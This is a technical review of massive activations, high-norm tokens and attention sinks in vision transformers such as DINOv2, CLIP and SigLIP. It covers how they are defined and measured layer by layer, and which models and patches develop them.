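# Massive activations in vision transformers: where they arise across layers and what they do

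## What a massive activation is

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers), and revises all the vectors together through a stack of layers. Most of the numbers stay small throughout, but in many large models a handful grow far larger than the rest, usually from the middle layers onwards. They appear in the same few positions of the vector and in only a few of the squares. Researchers call these numbers massive activations. They distort the maps that people use to see which parts of an image a model relies on. Researchers still disagree about what massive activations do. Some think they act as a constant in the network's calculations regardless of the image, others that they store information about the whole image, and others that they switch parts of the network off.

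### The parts of a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the design that later models follow. The model divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each 16 pixels square. A learned matrix converts the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector of fixed width, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The result is a patch token. One more token, [CLS], starts from a learned value instead of from pixels, and its final state represents the whole image. Each position in a token's vector is a channel. The "Large" model, ViT-L, has 1,024 channels, so at every stage it holds 197 × 1,024 numbers for this image, about 200,000, each of which is called an activation.

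ViT-L passes the tokens through 24 blocks. A block consists of an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither layer replaces the tokens. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))$$

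Here $z$ stands for the tokens that enter the block and LN for LayerNorm, a rescaling step. The running sum is called the residual stream, and "layer 13" means its state after the thirteenth block. In this arrangement, known as pre-norm, LayerNorm acts on the copy that each layer reads and leaves the sum itself unchanged. The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), applied LayerNorm after each addition, which brought the sum back to a standard size every time. In a pre-norm network, a large number added to the stream stays there until a later layer adds its negative.

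An attention layer contains several heads, 16 of them in ViT-L. Each head multiplies every normalised token by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d_k$ for the length of one key, the formula of Vaswani and colleagues is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

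For a single token $i$, this amounts to scoring its query against every key and turning the scores into weights. The weight on token $j$ is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

and the head's output at token $i$ is the average of all the values in those proportions. The weights are positive and add up to one, so they must land somewhere even when no token holds anything useful for that head. The exponential also turns modest leads into near-monopolies: if one token scores 8 and the other 196 score 0, that one token gets 94 percent of the weight. Laying the [CLS] token's weights out over the grid of patches gives an attention map, the usual picture of what a vision transformer draws on.

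The MLP has one hidden layer, with 4,096 units in ViT-L:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$$

GELU is a smooth function that lets positive inputs through and suppresses negative ones. An MLP neuron is one hidden unit, and *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) uses "activation" to mean the neuron's value after GELU. Each neuron has a column in $W_2$, which the layer multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the token. A neuron whose column has one very large entry can therefore raise one channel and barely change the others.

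LayerNorm comes from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*. For a token $x$ with $d$ channels,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}+b_i,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_{i} x_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i}(x_i-\mu)^2}$$

where the gain $g_i$ and bias $b_i$ are learned numbers, one pair per channel. Multiplying every entry of $x$ by the same factor multiplies $\sigma$ by that factor too, so the output does not change. LayerNorm discards a token's overall size and keeps only the proportions between its channels.

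### The models, and how the phenomenon came to light

The models researchers have examined differ mainly in what they learn from. DeiT-III learns from human class labels. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption end up with similar vectors. OpenCLIP is an open-source reproduction of CLIP, and SigLIP replaces CLIP's loss function with one based on the sigmoid. MAE, the masked autoencoder, hides part of each image and learns to reconstruct the missing pixels. DINO trains a student network, without labels or captions, to match the output of a teacher network on different crops of the same image. The teacher is a slowly changing average of the student's past versions. DINOv2 extends this to 142 million images. As *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) points out, it also learns to predict masked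 patches, an objective that DINO, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP lack and that encourages each token to keep local detail. DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scales the recipe to 7 billion parameters and distils the result into smaller models.

The attention maps of the first DINO pick out objects cleanly enough that LOST, an object-finding algorithm, builds on them. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that LOST did poorly on DINOv2, no better than on models trained with labels, although DINOv2 was the stronger model on most other tasks. DINOv2's attention maps had bright isolated spots, often in plain background. The spots matched patch tokens whose output vectors were about ten times as long as the others. Similar spots turned up in DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, so DINO's clean maps looked like the exception. To remove the spots, they trained models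 with registers, which are extra learned tokens that carry no patch and that the model discards at the output.

A few months later, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) described the same phenomenon, starting from text models. Sun's group found a few enormous individual numbers in these models and saw that attention concentrated on the tokens containing them. They then checked vision transformers and found such numbers in the ViT-L versions of CLIP and DINOv2, fewer than four per image, but none in the ViT-L version of MAE. Darcet's group had measured the lengths of whole vectors, while Sun's group measured single entries, and the literature has used two sets of terms ever since.

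### The criterion and a worked example

Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state (all tokens and channels at one layer) or more. They devised this rule for language models and describe it as loose. It works well in the language model LLaMA2-7B, where the largest activation is about 2,000, the median is about 0.2, and at most four of some 40,000 activations qualify.

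The rule carries over to images imperfectly. The fixed threshold of 100 depends on the scale of the residual stream, which has no effect on what a pre-norm network computes. If everything that enters the stream were doubled, from the initial patch vectors to the output of each attention and MLP layer, LayerNorm would cancel the factor of two wherever a layer read the stream, and the final answer would stay the same. But an activation of 60 would become 120 and pass the threshold. The ratio to the median would not change, but a factor of 1,000 is much stricter than it needs to be.

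Take a token with 1,024 channels. In 1,023 of them the entry is 1 or −1, in roughly equal numbers, and in the last it is 300. An ordinary token beside it has only entries of 1 and −1. The norm of a vector, its length, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

- ordinary token: √1,024 = 32
- token with the large entry: √(1,023 + 300²) ≈ 302

The large entry supplies 99 percent of the squared length. LayerNorm, with gains of 1 and biases of 0, leaves the ordinary token almost unchanged. For the token with the large entry, the mean is about 0.3 and σ is about 9.4, so the entry of 300 becomes about 32 and the rest shrink to a magnitude of about 0.1. The information about the patch in those other 1,023 channels therefore reaches the next layer at roughly a tenth of its usual strength. Two tokens that share this large entry and differ at random everywhere else would point in almost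 the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

This entry is not massive by the criterion of Sun's group, because its value of 300 is only 300 times the median. It still dominates its vector. With 1,024 channels, one entry contributes more to the vector's length than all the others combined once it passes about 32 times their typical size, the square root of the number of channels. Growth far beyond that point barely changes the entry's normalised value, which is what the layer reading the token receives. Raising the 300 to 3,000 would move that value from 31.8 to 31.98, just under its ceiling, though it would shrink the other channels further. For vision models it therefore makes more sense to use "massive activation" loosely, for a single number at one token and one channel that is far larger than the typical number there, and to treat the factor of 1,000 as a guide.

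### Four things that are easy to confuse

| Term | What is large | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Massive activation | a single number in the residual stream | one token, one channel |
| High-norm token | the length of a token's whole vector | one token, all channels taken together |
| Outlier channel | the entries in one channel | nearly every token |
| Attention sink | the share of attention that a token receives from many others, whatever the image shows | one token, often in many heads |

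A massive activation gives its token a large norm, but so can many moderately large entries. If every entry of the ordinary token above grew from 1 to 10, its norm would be 320, more than that of the token with the entry of 300, yet no single entry would stand out. LayerNorm would divide out the increase, and the next layer would receive the same input as before. Norm alone is therefore a poor guide to what a token does in later layers, and researchers use their judgement to set cutoffs for it. Darcet and colleagues chose 150 for the largest DINOv2 model, where most patch tokens have norms below 100 and 2.37 percent exceed the cutoff. Jiang and colleagues chose 75 for a smaller OpenCLIP model.

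Attention sinks are harder to distinguish from massive activations because the two tend to occur on the same tokens, though not always. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports two or three massive tokens per image and finds that they draw a large proportion of attention from all tokens. Some of them nevertheless fail a test for sinks, which requires that [CLS] give the token more weight than it gives itself. Baxevanakis and colleagues describe the opposite case in DINOv2 ViT-L, where a patch they call a high-attention token dominates the attention map but does not stand out in a map of token norms.

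Where they measured may partly explain that second case. Attention in the last block depends on the stream entering the block, but they measured norms in the stream leaving it. Sun and colleagues saw massive activations in this same model one layer before the end and none in the final output, so the patch could well have been a high-norm token when it entered the attention layer.

Language models provide cleaner evidence that sinks can exist without massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter text models from scratch with different normalisation schemes. Adding a second normalisation at the output of every layer cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of how common sinks are fell only from 46.0 to 44.7 percent. Replacing the usual normalisation with a function that squashes each entry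 separately cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink measure to 61.0 percent. The same numbers may not hold for images, but a large activation is evidently not the only way to produce a sink.

Outlier channels are the easiest to mistake for massive activations in a plot, since both appear as tall spikes. Sun and colleagues found that channel 927 in MAE ViT-L is large in every token. Siméoni and colleagues report channels in DINOv3 that are large across all patches and all images, and treat them separately from high-norm patches. Using an established definition, Sun and colleagues identified 10 and 25 outlier channels in two LLaMA2 language models, and none of these carried massive activations.

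Massive activations and outlier channels affect attention differently. If all tokens have the same large value in one channel, their keys all shift by about the same vector. For any given query, every score then changes by about the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change, so the outlier channel cannot favour one token over another. A massive activation shifts the keys of only a few tokens, and the softmax does not cancel that.

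## Measuring them layer by layer

Researchers find where massive activations arise by running a batch of images through a trained model, computing a summary statistic of the tokens at each layer, and looking for the layer where it jumps. They have used at least five different statistics, which can give different results for the same model. Some papers number layers from 0 and others from 1, so readers need to convert the layer numbers before comparing results.

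### The largest entries and the median

After each block, Sun and colleagues rank all of an image's individual activations by magnitude, record the three largest and the median, and average each of these over 1,000 images. The median shows the general scale of activations at that depth, which helps distinguish the onset of massive activations from general growth, where all four values would rise together. Massive activations first appear at layer 13 of 24 in CLIP ViT-L, and they appear in the later layers of DINOv2 ViT-L.

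These curves don't show which token or channel each large value belongs to. An outlier channel like the one in MAE ViT-L would also raise all three top curves, because its three largest entries would belong to three different tokens. In their language models, Sun's group checked that each of the three largest activations stayed at the same position in the hidden state through most of the middle layers. A vision study needs to make that check for each image, because the affected patches vary. The curves also have only one reading per block, so they can't show whether the attention layer or the MLP produced a jump.

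### Norms after every attention layer and every MLP

Jiang and colleagues compute the norm of every patch token at two points in each block, after the attention layer and after the MLP. At each point, they take the largest norm in each image and average it over 1,000 images. This average jumps at the MLP of layer 6 in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and at the MLP of layer 17 in DINOv2 ViT-L.

A single patch token with a large norm can raise the maximum patch norm, so this maximum is a sensitive way to find the layer where large norms first appear. It doesn't show how many patches have large norms, and because it is based on norms, it doesn't show whether a single entry is responsible. It also excludes [CLS] and any register tokens.

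### The distribution of norms, and a cutoff

Counting high-norm tokens requires a cutoff. Darcet and colleagues plotted the norms of all output patches from a small set of images and found two separate humps, so they could choose a cutoff of 150 by eye. They warn that this value can vary across models. When they plotted the norms at each layer of DINOv2 ViT-g, the high-norm group separated from the rest around layer 15 of 40.

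Jiang's group used a norm cutoff of 75 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and 150 for DINOv2 ViT-L. In the DINOv2 model they identified the outliers one block before the end, because the largest norms fall in the last block. A cutoff that works for one model can't be assumed to work for another, even in the same family. Baxevanakis and colleagues found much higher norms in OpenCLIP ViT-B than in the larger OpenCLIP ViT-H, so using one model's cutoff on the other would miscount the outliers.

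Baxevanakis's group avoided the problem by setting each model's threshold at the 98th percentile of its token norms over 5,000 images. This adapts to the scale of the model, but it labels 2 percent of tokens as outliers, or about five in an image of 256 patches, whether or not the model has any. DINOv2 ViT-S has no visible artifacts in its norm maps, yet the rule still labeled some of its tokens as outliers. A linear probe classified images from those tokens with 57.0 percent accuracy, against 55.6 percent from the other patches, so they were probably the upper end of an ordinary distribution. A percentile can't show that a model has two groups of tokens, but it is a reasonable way to select tokens once a histogram has shown that it does.

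### The largest input to the second MLP matrix

Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025) took another measurement in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, a paper on quantization, which means storing a network's numbers with fewer bits to make it run faster. For each image, they recorded the largest MLP neuron activation across all tokens, just before the layer multiplies the activations by its second matrix, $W_2$. They then averaged these maxima over the ImageNet validation set.

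Kim's group looked there because large activations can make a quantized model less accurate. At the layer most sensitive to quantization, the maximum activation averaged 41 in CLIP, 93 in OpenCLIP, 36 in SigLIP and 148 in SigLIP2, all in base-size models. If 256 evenly spaced levels cover the range from 0 to 148, they are about 0.58 apart, and every value below 0.29 rounds to zero. When the group quantized one layer at a time to 8 bits, the largest losses of accuracy came from the MLPs of one or two middle blocks, the same blocks where the large activations began. DINOv2 also lost accuracy when other layers were quantized.

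These entries are neuron values inside the MLP that have not yet reached the residual stream, so they are not massive activations in the sense used here. A large neuron value changes the stream little if the neuron's column of $W_2$ is small. A massive activation also stays in the stream after the MLP has written it, while the neuron values in later blocks may be ordinary. This measurement is therefore best for finding the block that writes the massive activation, and Sun's threshold of 100 does not apply to it.

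### The share of attention received

Attention measures locate sinks, which may or may not coincide with high-norm tokens. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, a web article from 2026, adds up the attention each token receives from all $N$ tokens and compares the largest total with the median:

$$c_j=\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_{ij},\qquad r=\frac{\max_j c_j}{\operatorname{median}_j c_j}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. If all tokens attended evenly, $r$ and every $c_j$ would be 1.

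The ratio $r$ is easy to misread as a share of attention. If one of a model's 257 tokens takes half of all attention and the other 256 split the rest evenly, $r$ is 256. If two tokens take 49 percent each, each receives slightly less than the single sink did, but $r$ rises above 6,000 because the other 255 tokens split only 2 percent. Reports of $r$ should therefore also give the share. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the strongest sink in image generators receives at most about 10 percent of the attention, with the peak in a middle layer.

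Other researchers look only at the attention that [CLS] gives. Jiang's group takes the largest weight that [CLS] gives to any patch in any head. The sink test in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* compares the weight [CLS] gives a patch with the weight it gives itself, using the average over heads, usually at layer 13 in CLIP ViT-L and layer 20 in DINOv2 ViT-L. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the attention of [CLS] to itself dominates the early layers of DINOv2 and then declines. The test's threshold therefore changes with depth, and a patch could fail early and pass later without receiving any more attention.

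*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* also describes a way to find tokens whose activations are not yet large but could become so. The procedure masks the detected sinks from layer 9 of CLIP ViT-L onwards, reruns the model up to layer 13, adds any new sinks to the list, and repeats until no more appear. The other measurements would miss these substitutes, which are ordinary tokens until the original sinks are masked.

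### Where the onset falls

The table gives each onset as published and then converts it to blocks counted from 1.

| Model | What the researchers measured | Onset as published | Counted from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | three largest entries (Sun and colleagues) | layer 13, numbered from 1 | block 13 of 24 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | largest patch norm (Jiang and colleagues) | MLP of layer 17, numbered from 0 | block 18 of 24 |
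| DINOv2 ViT-g | distribution of norms (Darcet and colleagues) | around layer 15, numbering unstated | about block 15 of 40 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | largest patch norm (Jiang and colleagues) | MLP of layer 6, probably numbered from 0 | block 7 of 12 |
| SigLIP-B/16 and similar encoders | largest input to $W_2$ (Kim and colleagues) | blocks 5 to 8, numbering unstated | blocks 5–8 or 6–9 of 12 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | norm of the sink tokens (*Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*) | MLP of layer 8, numbered from 0 | block 9 of 12 |

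The layer numbering has to be inferred from details in the papers. Sun's group writes the input to the first layer as $h_0$, so their layer 13 is the output of the thirteenth block. Jiang's group shows attention maps for DINOv2 layers 0 to 23, so their layer 17 is the eighteenth block. Their search for the responsible neurons in OpenCLIP also counts from 0, so their OpenCLIP layer numbers probably do too. Kim's group gives blocks 5 to 8 as typical of the vision encoders they tested, not as a figure for SigLIP alone.

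Converting the layer numbers removes one apparent disagreement about the onset. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* describes massive tokens in CLIP ViT-L that emerge in layers 9 and 10, mature in layers 11 and 12, and stay stable from layer 13. The paper numbers layers from 0, so its layer 12 is the thirteenth block, where Sun's group reports the onset. The two accounts still differ on how sudden the process is, perhaps because a token can have a noticeably larger norm than its neighbours before any one entry is large enough to count as massive.

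In the vision models in the table, massive activations first appear roughly 40 to 75 percent of the way through the network. In language models they appear much earlier. Sun and colleagues found them starting at layer 2 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, and at layer 4 of 40 in LLaMA2-13B. In LLaMA2-7B the values then stay almost constant until layer 30. Vision encoders trained with registers are closer to this pattern, since Kim's group saw large entries emerge from the early layers of these models.

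### How choices change the picture

Most vision transformers apply a final LayerNorm to the output tokens, which removes high norms. The two tokens from the earlier example, with norms of 32 and 302, would both have a norm of 32 afterward, though a plot of individual entries within a token would still show the large one. Baxevanakis's group measures norms before the final LayerNorm for this reason. Ready-made features may come from before or after it, so it helps to check which version the software returns.

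Measuring norms only at the output can miss tokens that had large norms in the middle of the network. DINOv2 ViT-B may be an example. Baxevanakis and colleagues saw no outliers in its output norms, while *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* reports norms above 400 in its later middle layers.

Averaging over patches can hide a few very large norms. If 3 of 256 patches have a norm of 302 and the rest have a norm of 32, the maximum is 302 but the mean is only 35, which is easy to overlook on a plot. Averaging over heads can hide a sink in the same way. If a token takes 94 percent of the attention in one of 16 heads and an even share in the other 15, its average is about 6 percent. Averaging over images can make a sudden jump look gradual. If the jump happens one block later in some images than in others, the averaged curve climbs over two blocks.

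Patches, [CLS] and registers each need their own curve, for both activation size and attention. In the register-trained version of DINOv2 ViT-g, Sun's group found massive activations in one of the four registers and in no patch. A maximum over patches would miss these activations, and a maximum over all tokens would hide the difference from the model without registers. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* reports that [CLS] gives about 20 percent of its attention to the registers by layer 6 in DINOv2 with registers, and 28.7 percent at layer 11 in DINOv3. An even spread over all 261 tokens would give the four registers 1.5 percent.

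When Kim's group blacked out the background in images given to SigLIP-B/16, massive activations appeared in earlier blocks and reached higher values than with the original images. Removing the foreground instead hardly changed the layer-by-layer curve. The layer where massive activations first appear therefore depends on the images as well as the model.

### Four models on the same measures

*Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* applies the same two measures, the attention ratio $r$ and the growth of norms, to several kinds of model, including DiT, a diffusion transformer that generates images by removing noise over many steps.

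| Model | Which tokens become sinks | Peak $r$ | Norm growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | four patches in the top-left corner, in every image | 292 | 48-fold |
| CLIP | [CLS] in early and final layers; patches that vary by image in the middle | 110 | none |
| SigLIP | four patches in the bottom-left corner, fixed by layer 4 | 353 | 5.6-fold |
| DiT | weak, temporary sinks in the middle layers | 3.7 | 1.17-fold |

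SigLIP has the strongest sinks in the table, but its norms grow far less than those of DINOv2, so neither column predicts the other. In DINOv2, attention to the corner patches builds up from the first layer, but their norms barely change until layer 8, where the MLP raises them from 7.8 to 407. The onset therefore appears several layers earlier when measured by attention than when measured by norm.

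The measured size of this jump depends on the comparison, so a ratio means little unless the report also names the denominator. The corner patches' norm becomes 52 times what it was just before the MLP. For the same jump, the article gives 48 as the overall norm ratio, and its baseline norms for a corner patch (452) and a central patch (14.8) give a ratio of 31.

The DiT row is hard to compare with the share of about 10 percent in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*. In a model with 256 tokens and otherwise even attention, a ratio of 3.7 would give a share of 1.4 percent, and a 10 percent share would require a ratio of about 28. The gap could come from different models, token counts or denoising steps, since that paper finds that attention is most concentrated in early steps.

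The CLIP row seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues, who found massive activations in CLIP from layer 13 onwards. Measuring norms rather than single entries does not explain the conflict. If the ordinary entries of a 1,024-channel token follow a bell curve, the token's norm is about 47 times the median magnitude of its entries. An entry 1,000 times that median would make the token's norm about 21 times that of its neighbours, so a plot of its norm could not stay flat unless the model's outlier channels already gave every token a large norm.

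One likely reason is that the two studies used different models. Sun's result is for CLIP ViT-L, which has 24 blocks, while the *Anatomy* article used ViT-B, which has 12. Size can't fully explain the difference, though, because Jiang's group found high-norm patches in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, which has the same architecture but different training data.

The choice of token may matter more. The strongest sink in the *Anatomy* article's CLIP is [CLS], whereas Sun's massive activations are in patches. If the norm curve follows [CLS], it could stay flat while a few patches grow. The article hints at this when it reports that the patches that act as sinks in CLIP's middle layers have almost identical vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.996 to 0.999, as tokens that share one dominant entry would. Plotting the three largest entries and the largest norm for patches alone, in the same CLIP ViT-B model,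 would show whether this happens. Until then, the flat norms are a finding about one CLIP model and should not be extended to CLIP ViT-L.

### A procedure for a new model

1. **Write down the layout.** Note the number of blocks, the number of channels, and the positions of [CLS], registers and patches. Call the input to the first block layer 0, so that layer N is the output of block N. Check that the model is pre-norm.

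2. **Record the stream twice per block.** Run about 1,000 ordinary images at the model's native resolution. Read the residual stream after each attention layer and after each MLP, and take the last reading before the final LayerNorm. For a ViT-L with 257 tokens this comes to about 13 million numbers per image, so compute the summaries during the run and discard the rest.

3. **Keep the positions with the values.** At each reading, store the three largest magnitudes with their token and channel, the median magnitude, and the largest and median patch norms. Do this separately for patches, [CLS] and registers.

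4. **Rule out outlier channels.** Take the channel with the largest entry and look at its values in all the other tokens. If they are nearly as large, it is an outlier channel. If only a few tokens stand out, the entries are candidates for massive activations. Report their ratio to the median.

5. **Date the onset in each image.** Find the reading where the ratio of the largest to the median patch norm rises most sharply, and note whether it follows an attention layer or an MLP. Report how the onset varies between images as well as the averaged curve.

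6. **Choose a cutoff from a histogram.** Plot the patch norms on a logarithmic scale at a layer after the onset and before the last block. If there are two groups, put the cutoff in the gap and report the percentage of patches above it. If there is only one group, report that the model has no distinct high-norm patches at that layer.

7. **Measure attention separately.** For each head in each block, compute the share of attention that every token receives, from all tokens and from [CLS] alone. Compare the attention in block N + 1 with the norms at layer N, because that is the stream the attention layer reads.

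8. **Look inside the MLP at the onset.** Record the neuron activations just before $W_2$ at the affected patches and at a random selection of others. Multiply each neuron's activation by its column of $W_2$ to see how much it adds to the channels found in step 4.

9. **Test the code on a known model.** With DINOv2 ViT-L, the largest patch norm should jump at the MLP of the eighteenth block. If the jump appears at the seventeenth or nineteenth, the numbering is probably off by one.

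## Which models develop them, in which patches, and why so late

Whether a vision transformer develops massive activations depends on its size, how long it trains and what it learns from. Researchers have rarely varied one of these while holding the others fixed, so the evidence comes mostly from comparing finished models that differ in several ways.

### Size, training length and objective

Darcet and colleagues compared DINOv2 models of six sizes. Only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had high-norm patches in their output. In the giant model, these patches appeared only after the first third of training. But OpenCLIP and DeiT-III have high-norm patches at size Base as well as Large, so the training method matters too. The group could not fully determine which aspects of training were responsible.

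Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the analysis on published models and extended it to smaller ones. They confirmed that large models are prone to high-norm patches, but also found them in DeiT-III Small and Medium. The table combines the two groups' results with those of Sun and colleagues for MAE.

| Model family | What it learns from | Sizes with high-norm patches | Sizes without |
|---|---|---|---|
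| DeiT-III | class labels | Small, Medium, Base, Large, Huge | none found |
| OpenCLIP | captions | Base, Large, Huge, giant | none found |
| DINOv2 | other crops of the image, and masked patches | Large, Huge, giant | Tiny, Small, Base |
| DINO | other crops of the image | none found | Small, Base |
| MAE | missing pixels | none found | Base, Large |

For MAE, Sun's group looked for massive activations directly. MAE ViT-L has none, only the outlier channel 927 described earlier.

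The size threshold for DINOv2 depends on the layer measured. The Base model has large norms in its later middle layers but looks ordinary at the output, and Sun's group found no massive activations at any layer of the Small model. The threshold therefore probably lies between Small and Base for the middle layers, and between Base and Large for the output. Even the Large model is borderline, since Baxevanakis's group found its norm map much cleaner than the giant model's. They used the released model, trained on 142 million images, whereas Darcet's group trained their own Large models on the smaller ImageNet-22k for some experiments. This may account for the difference.

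Long training could explain why some small models have high-norm patches. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) describes many hot spots in irrelevant parts of the image in DeiT-III Small. It names training length as a plausible cause, because the model is too small for its size to explain them. High-norm patches don't require an enormous dataset. In *Procedural Core*, Shinnick, Internò and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary ViT-B for 300 epochs on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet-1k. At the block where the high-norm group stood out most clearly, it contained 2.20 percent of the patch tokens, close to the 2.37 percent in the output of DINOv2 ViT-g.

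Smaller models can also develop large activations. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a ViT-Tiny on CIFAR and a ViT-Small on Imagenette, both small image datasets. The sum of the three largest activations, a looser measure than Sun's criterion, rose late in training. In ViT-Small, the large values were in [CLS], starting in the early layers. These models may therefore be doing something different from large models that put massive activations in background patches.

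The training objective may affect the model size at which high-norm patches appear. MAE reconstructs missing pixels and DINOv2 predicts masked patches, and both tasks are harder if the model discards a patch's content. DeiT-III and OpenCLIP are trained only on an output for the whole image, so they can discard a patch with little harm to that output, and they do show high-norm patches at smaller sizes. DINO doesn't fit this explanation, since its Small and Base models have no high-norm patches even though it also lacks a patch-level objective. MAE differs from the other models in more than its objective, because it also has an extra dummy token during pretraining, which Sun's group treats as a register.

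Baxevanakis's group also examined two hierarchical designs, PVT and Swin, which merge patches into coarser grids as the image passes through the network. PVT reduces the number of keys and values in each attention layer, and Swin restricts attention to small windows. In every PVT model except the smallest, including one with only 25 million parameters, the token norms fell into two separate groups. In Swin, the high-norm tokens formed clusters that matched meaningful regions of the image, unlike the isolated spots in ordinary vision transformers.

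### Which patches become high-norm

In DINOv2 ViT-g, high-norm tokens tend to arise where a patch looks like the patches around it. Darcet's group measured the cosine similarity between each patch's vector and those of its four immediate neighbours, right after the patch embedding. Patches whose output norm later exceeded 150 were much more similar to their neighbours than other patches. Many came from uniform background, where a patch adds little information beyond what its neighbours provide. At the reported rate of 2.37 percent, an image of 256 patches would have about six high-norm tokens.

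Baxevanakis's group reproduced this result and found that high-norm patches in the giant model were about 2.5 times as likely as others to come from such low-information areas. DeiT-III Medium and OpenCLIP Base showed the same pattern. The pattern was reversed in DINOv2 Small, where the patches with the top 2 percent of norms were less like their neighbours. That model has no distinct high-norm group, so it serves as a control showing that a slightly larger norm than usual does not by itself indicate plain background.

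The pattern was weak in Swin-S. In PVT-b2, both high-norm and ordinary patches had almost no similarity to their neighbours, so similarity could not explain which patches became high-norm.

Similarity to neighbouring patches also can't fully explain which patches become high-norm in ordinary vision transformers. A clear sky may fill dozens of similar patches, but only a few become high-norm. When *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* masks the original sinks, other patches take their place, which shows that more patches can become sinks than normally do.

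In some models, such as DINOv2 Base with its fixed corner sinks, position seems to matter more than content. PVT-b2 may be another. A linear classifier trained to predict the position of each of its high-norm tokens was right 100 percent of the time. Baxevanakis and colleagues suggest that these tokens preserve coarse spatial structure. But PVT's final grid has only 49 tokens for a standard 224-pixel image, so selecting the top 2 percent picks about one per image. A simpler possibility is that this token is always in the same position, which would leave the classifier only one answer to learn.

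By the middle layers, these tokens have little in common with the patches they started from. Kim and colleagues compared tokens from 64 images in SigLIP-B/16 at the input to the second MLP matrix. The tokens with the largest activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 across images, compared with 0.26 for ordinary tokens.

### Why they appear in the middle layers

Kim and colleagues propose that massive activations start late in vision models because identifying uninformative patches takes several blocks. In language models, some tokens, such as the start-of-sequence marker, carry little meaning in any text, so an early layer can identify them. A blue patch in an image, however, might be empty sky or part of a car, and the network has to compare it with the rest of the image to distinguish the two.

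They tested this with the blacked-out backgrounds described earlier, using images from ImageNet-9, a dataset that separates objects from their backgrounds. If finding uninformative patches causes the delay, blank backgrounds should shorten it. With blank backgrounds, the largest MLP activations did come earlier, and they also grew larger. Removing the object instead changed little.

Results from DINOv2 models trained with registers further support this explanation. In these models, the large activations began in the second layer. A register starts as the same learned vector in every image, so an early block can recognise it without examining the patches.

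The blank-background test has several other possible explanations:

- **The network may need time to move information.** Sun and colleagues suggested, for language models, that the early layers pass a token's meaning on to other tokens before a massive activation overwrites it. A blank patch has nothing to pass on, so this would also produce an earlier onset.
- **Neurons may respond directly to blank pixels.** A large area of identical patches is unusual in a photograph. It could activate the relevant neurons strongly without any judgement about which patches matter.
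- **The number of blank patches may matter.** Blanking the background creates many plain patches at once, which makes it more likely that at least one will produce a large activation early.

The background-only result is also hard to interpret. If removing the object left a blank hole, it should have been as easy to recognise as a blank background, and the onset should have come earlier in these images too. If background texture filled the hole, the model still had to find uninformative patches, so the hypothesis predicts an unchanged curve. A better test would keep the number of blank patches fixed and vary only whether they replaced object or background. Filling those patches with different colours or faint noise would help show whether the neurons were simply responding to uniform black.

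Like registers, [CLS] starts as the same learned vector in every image, so even models without registers have a token that they could identify from the first block. Yet large models such as CLIP ViT-L develop massive activations only in the middle layers, and in patches rather than [CLS]. A predictable starting vector is therefore not enough to bring the onset forward. The token may also have to be one that the model can overwrite without losing information it needs, which would rule out [CLS] because it has to summarise the image.

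DINOv2 Base provides more direct evidence against the hypothesis. It has sinks at fixed corner positions, which can be located without using the image content, yet their norms barely change until the ninth block. Something other than the search for uninformative patches must delay the jump in their norms.

### Competing explanations for why they develop

Darcet's group proposed that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. This would explain why high-norm patches tend to resemble their neighbours, and why the high norms disappear from patches when registers are added. But registers could also hold a constant or absorb surplus attention from a head. Their success shows that the model can use other tokens in place of the patches, but not what it uses either for.

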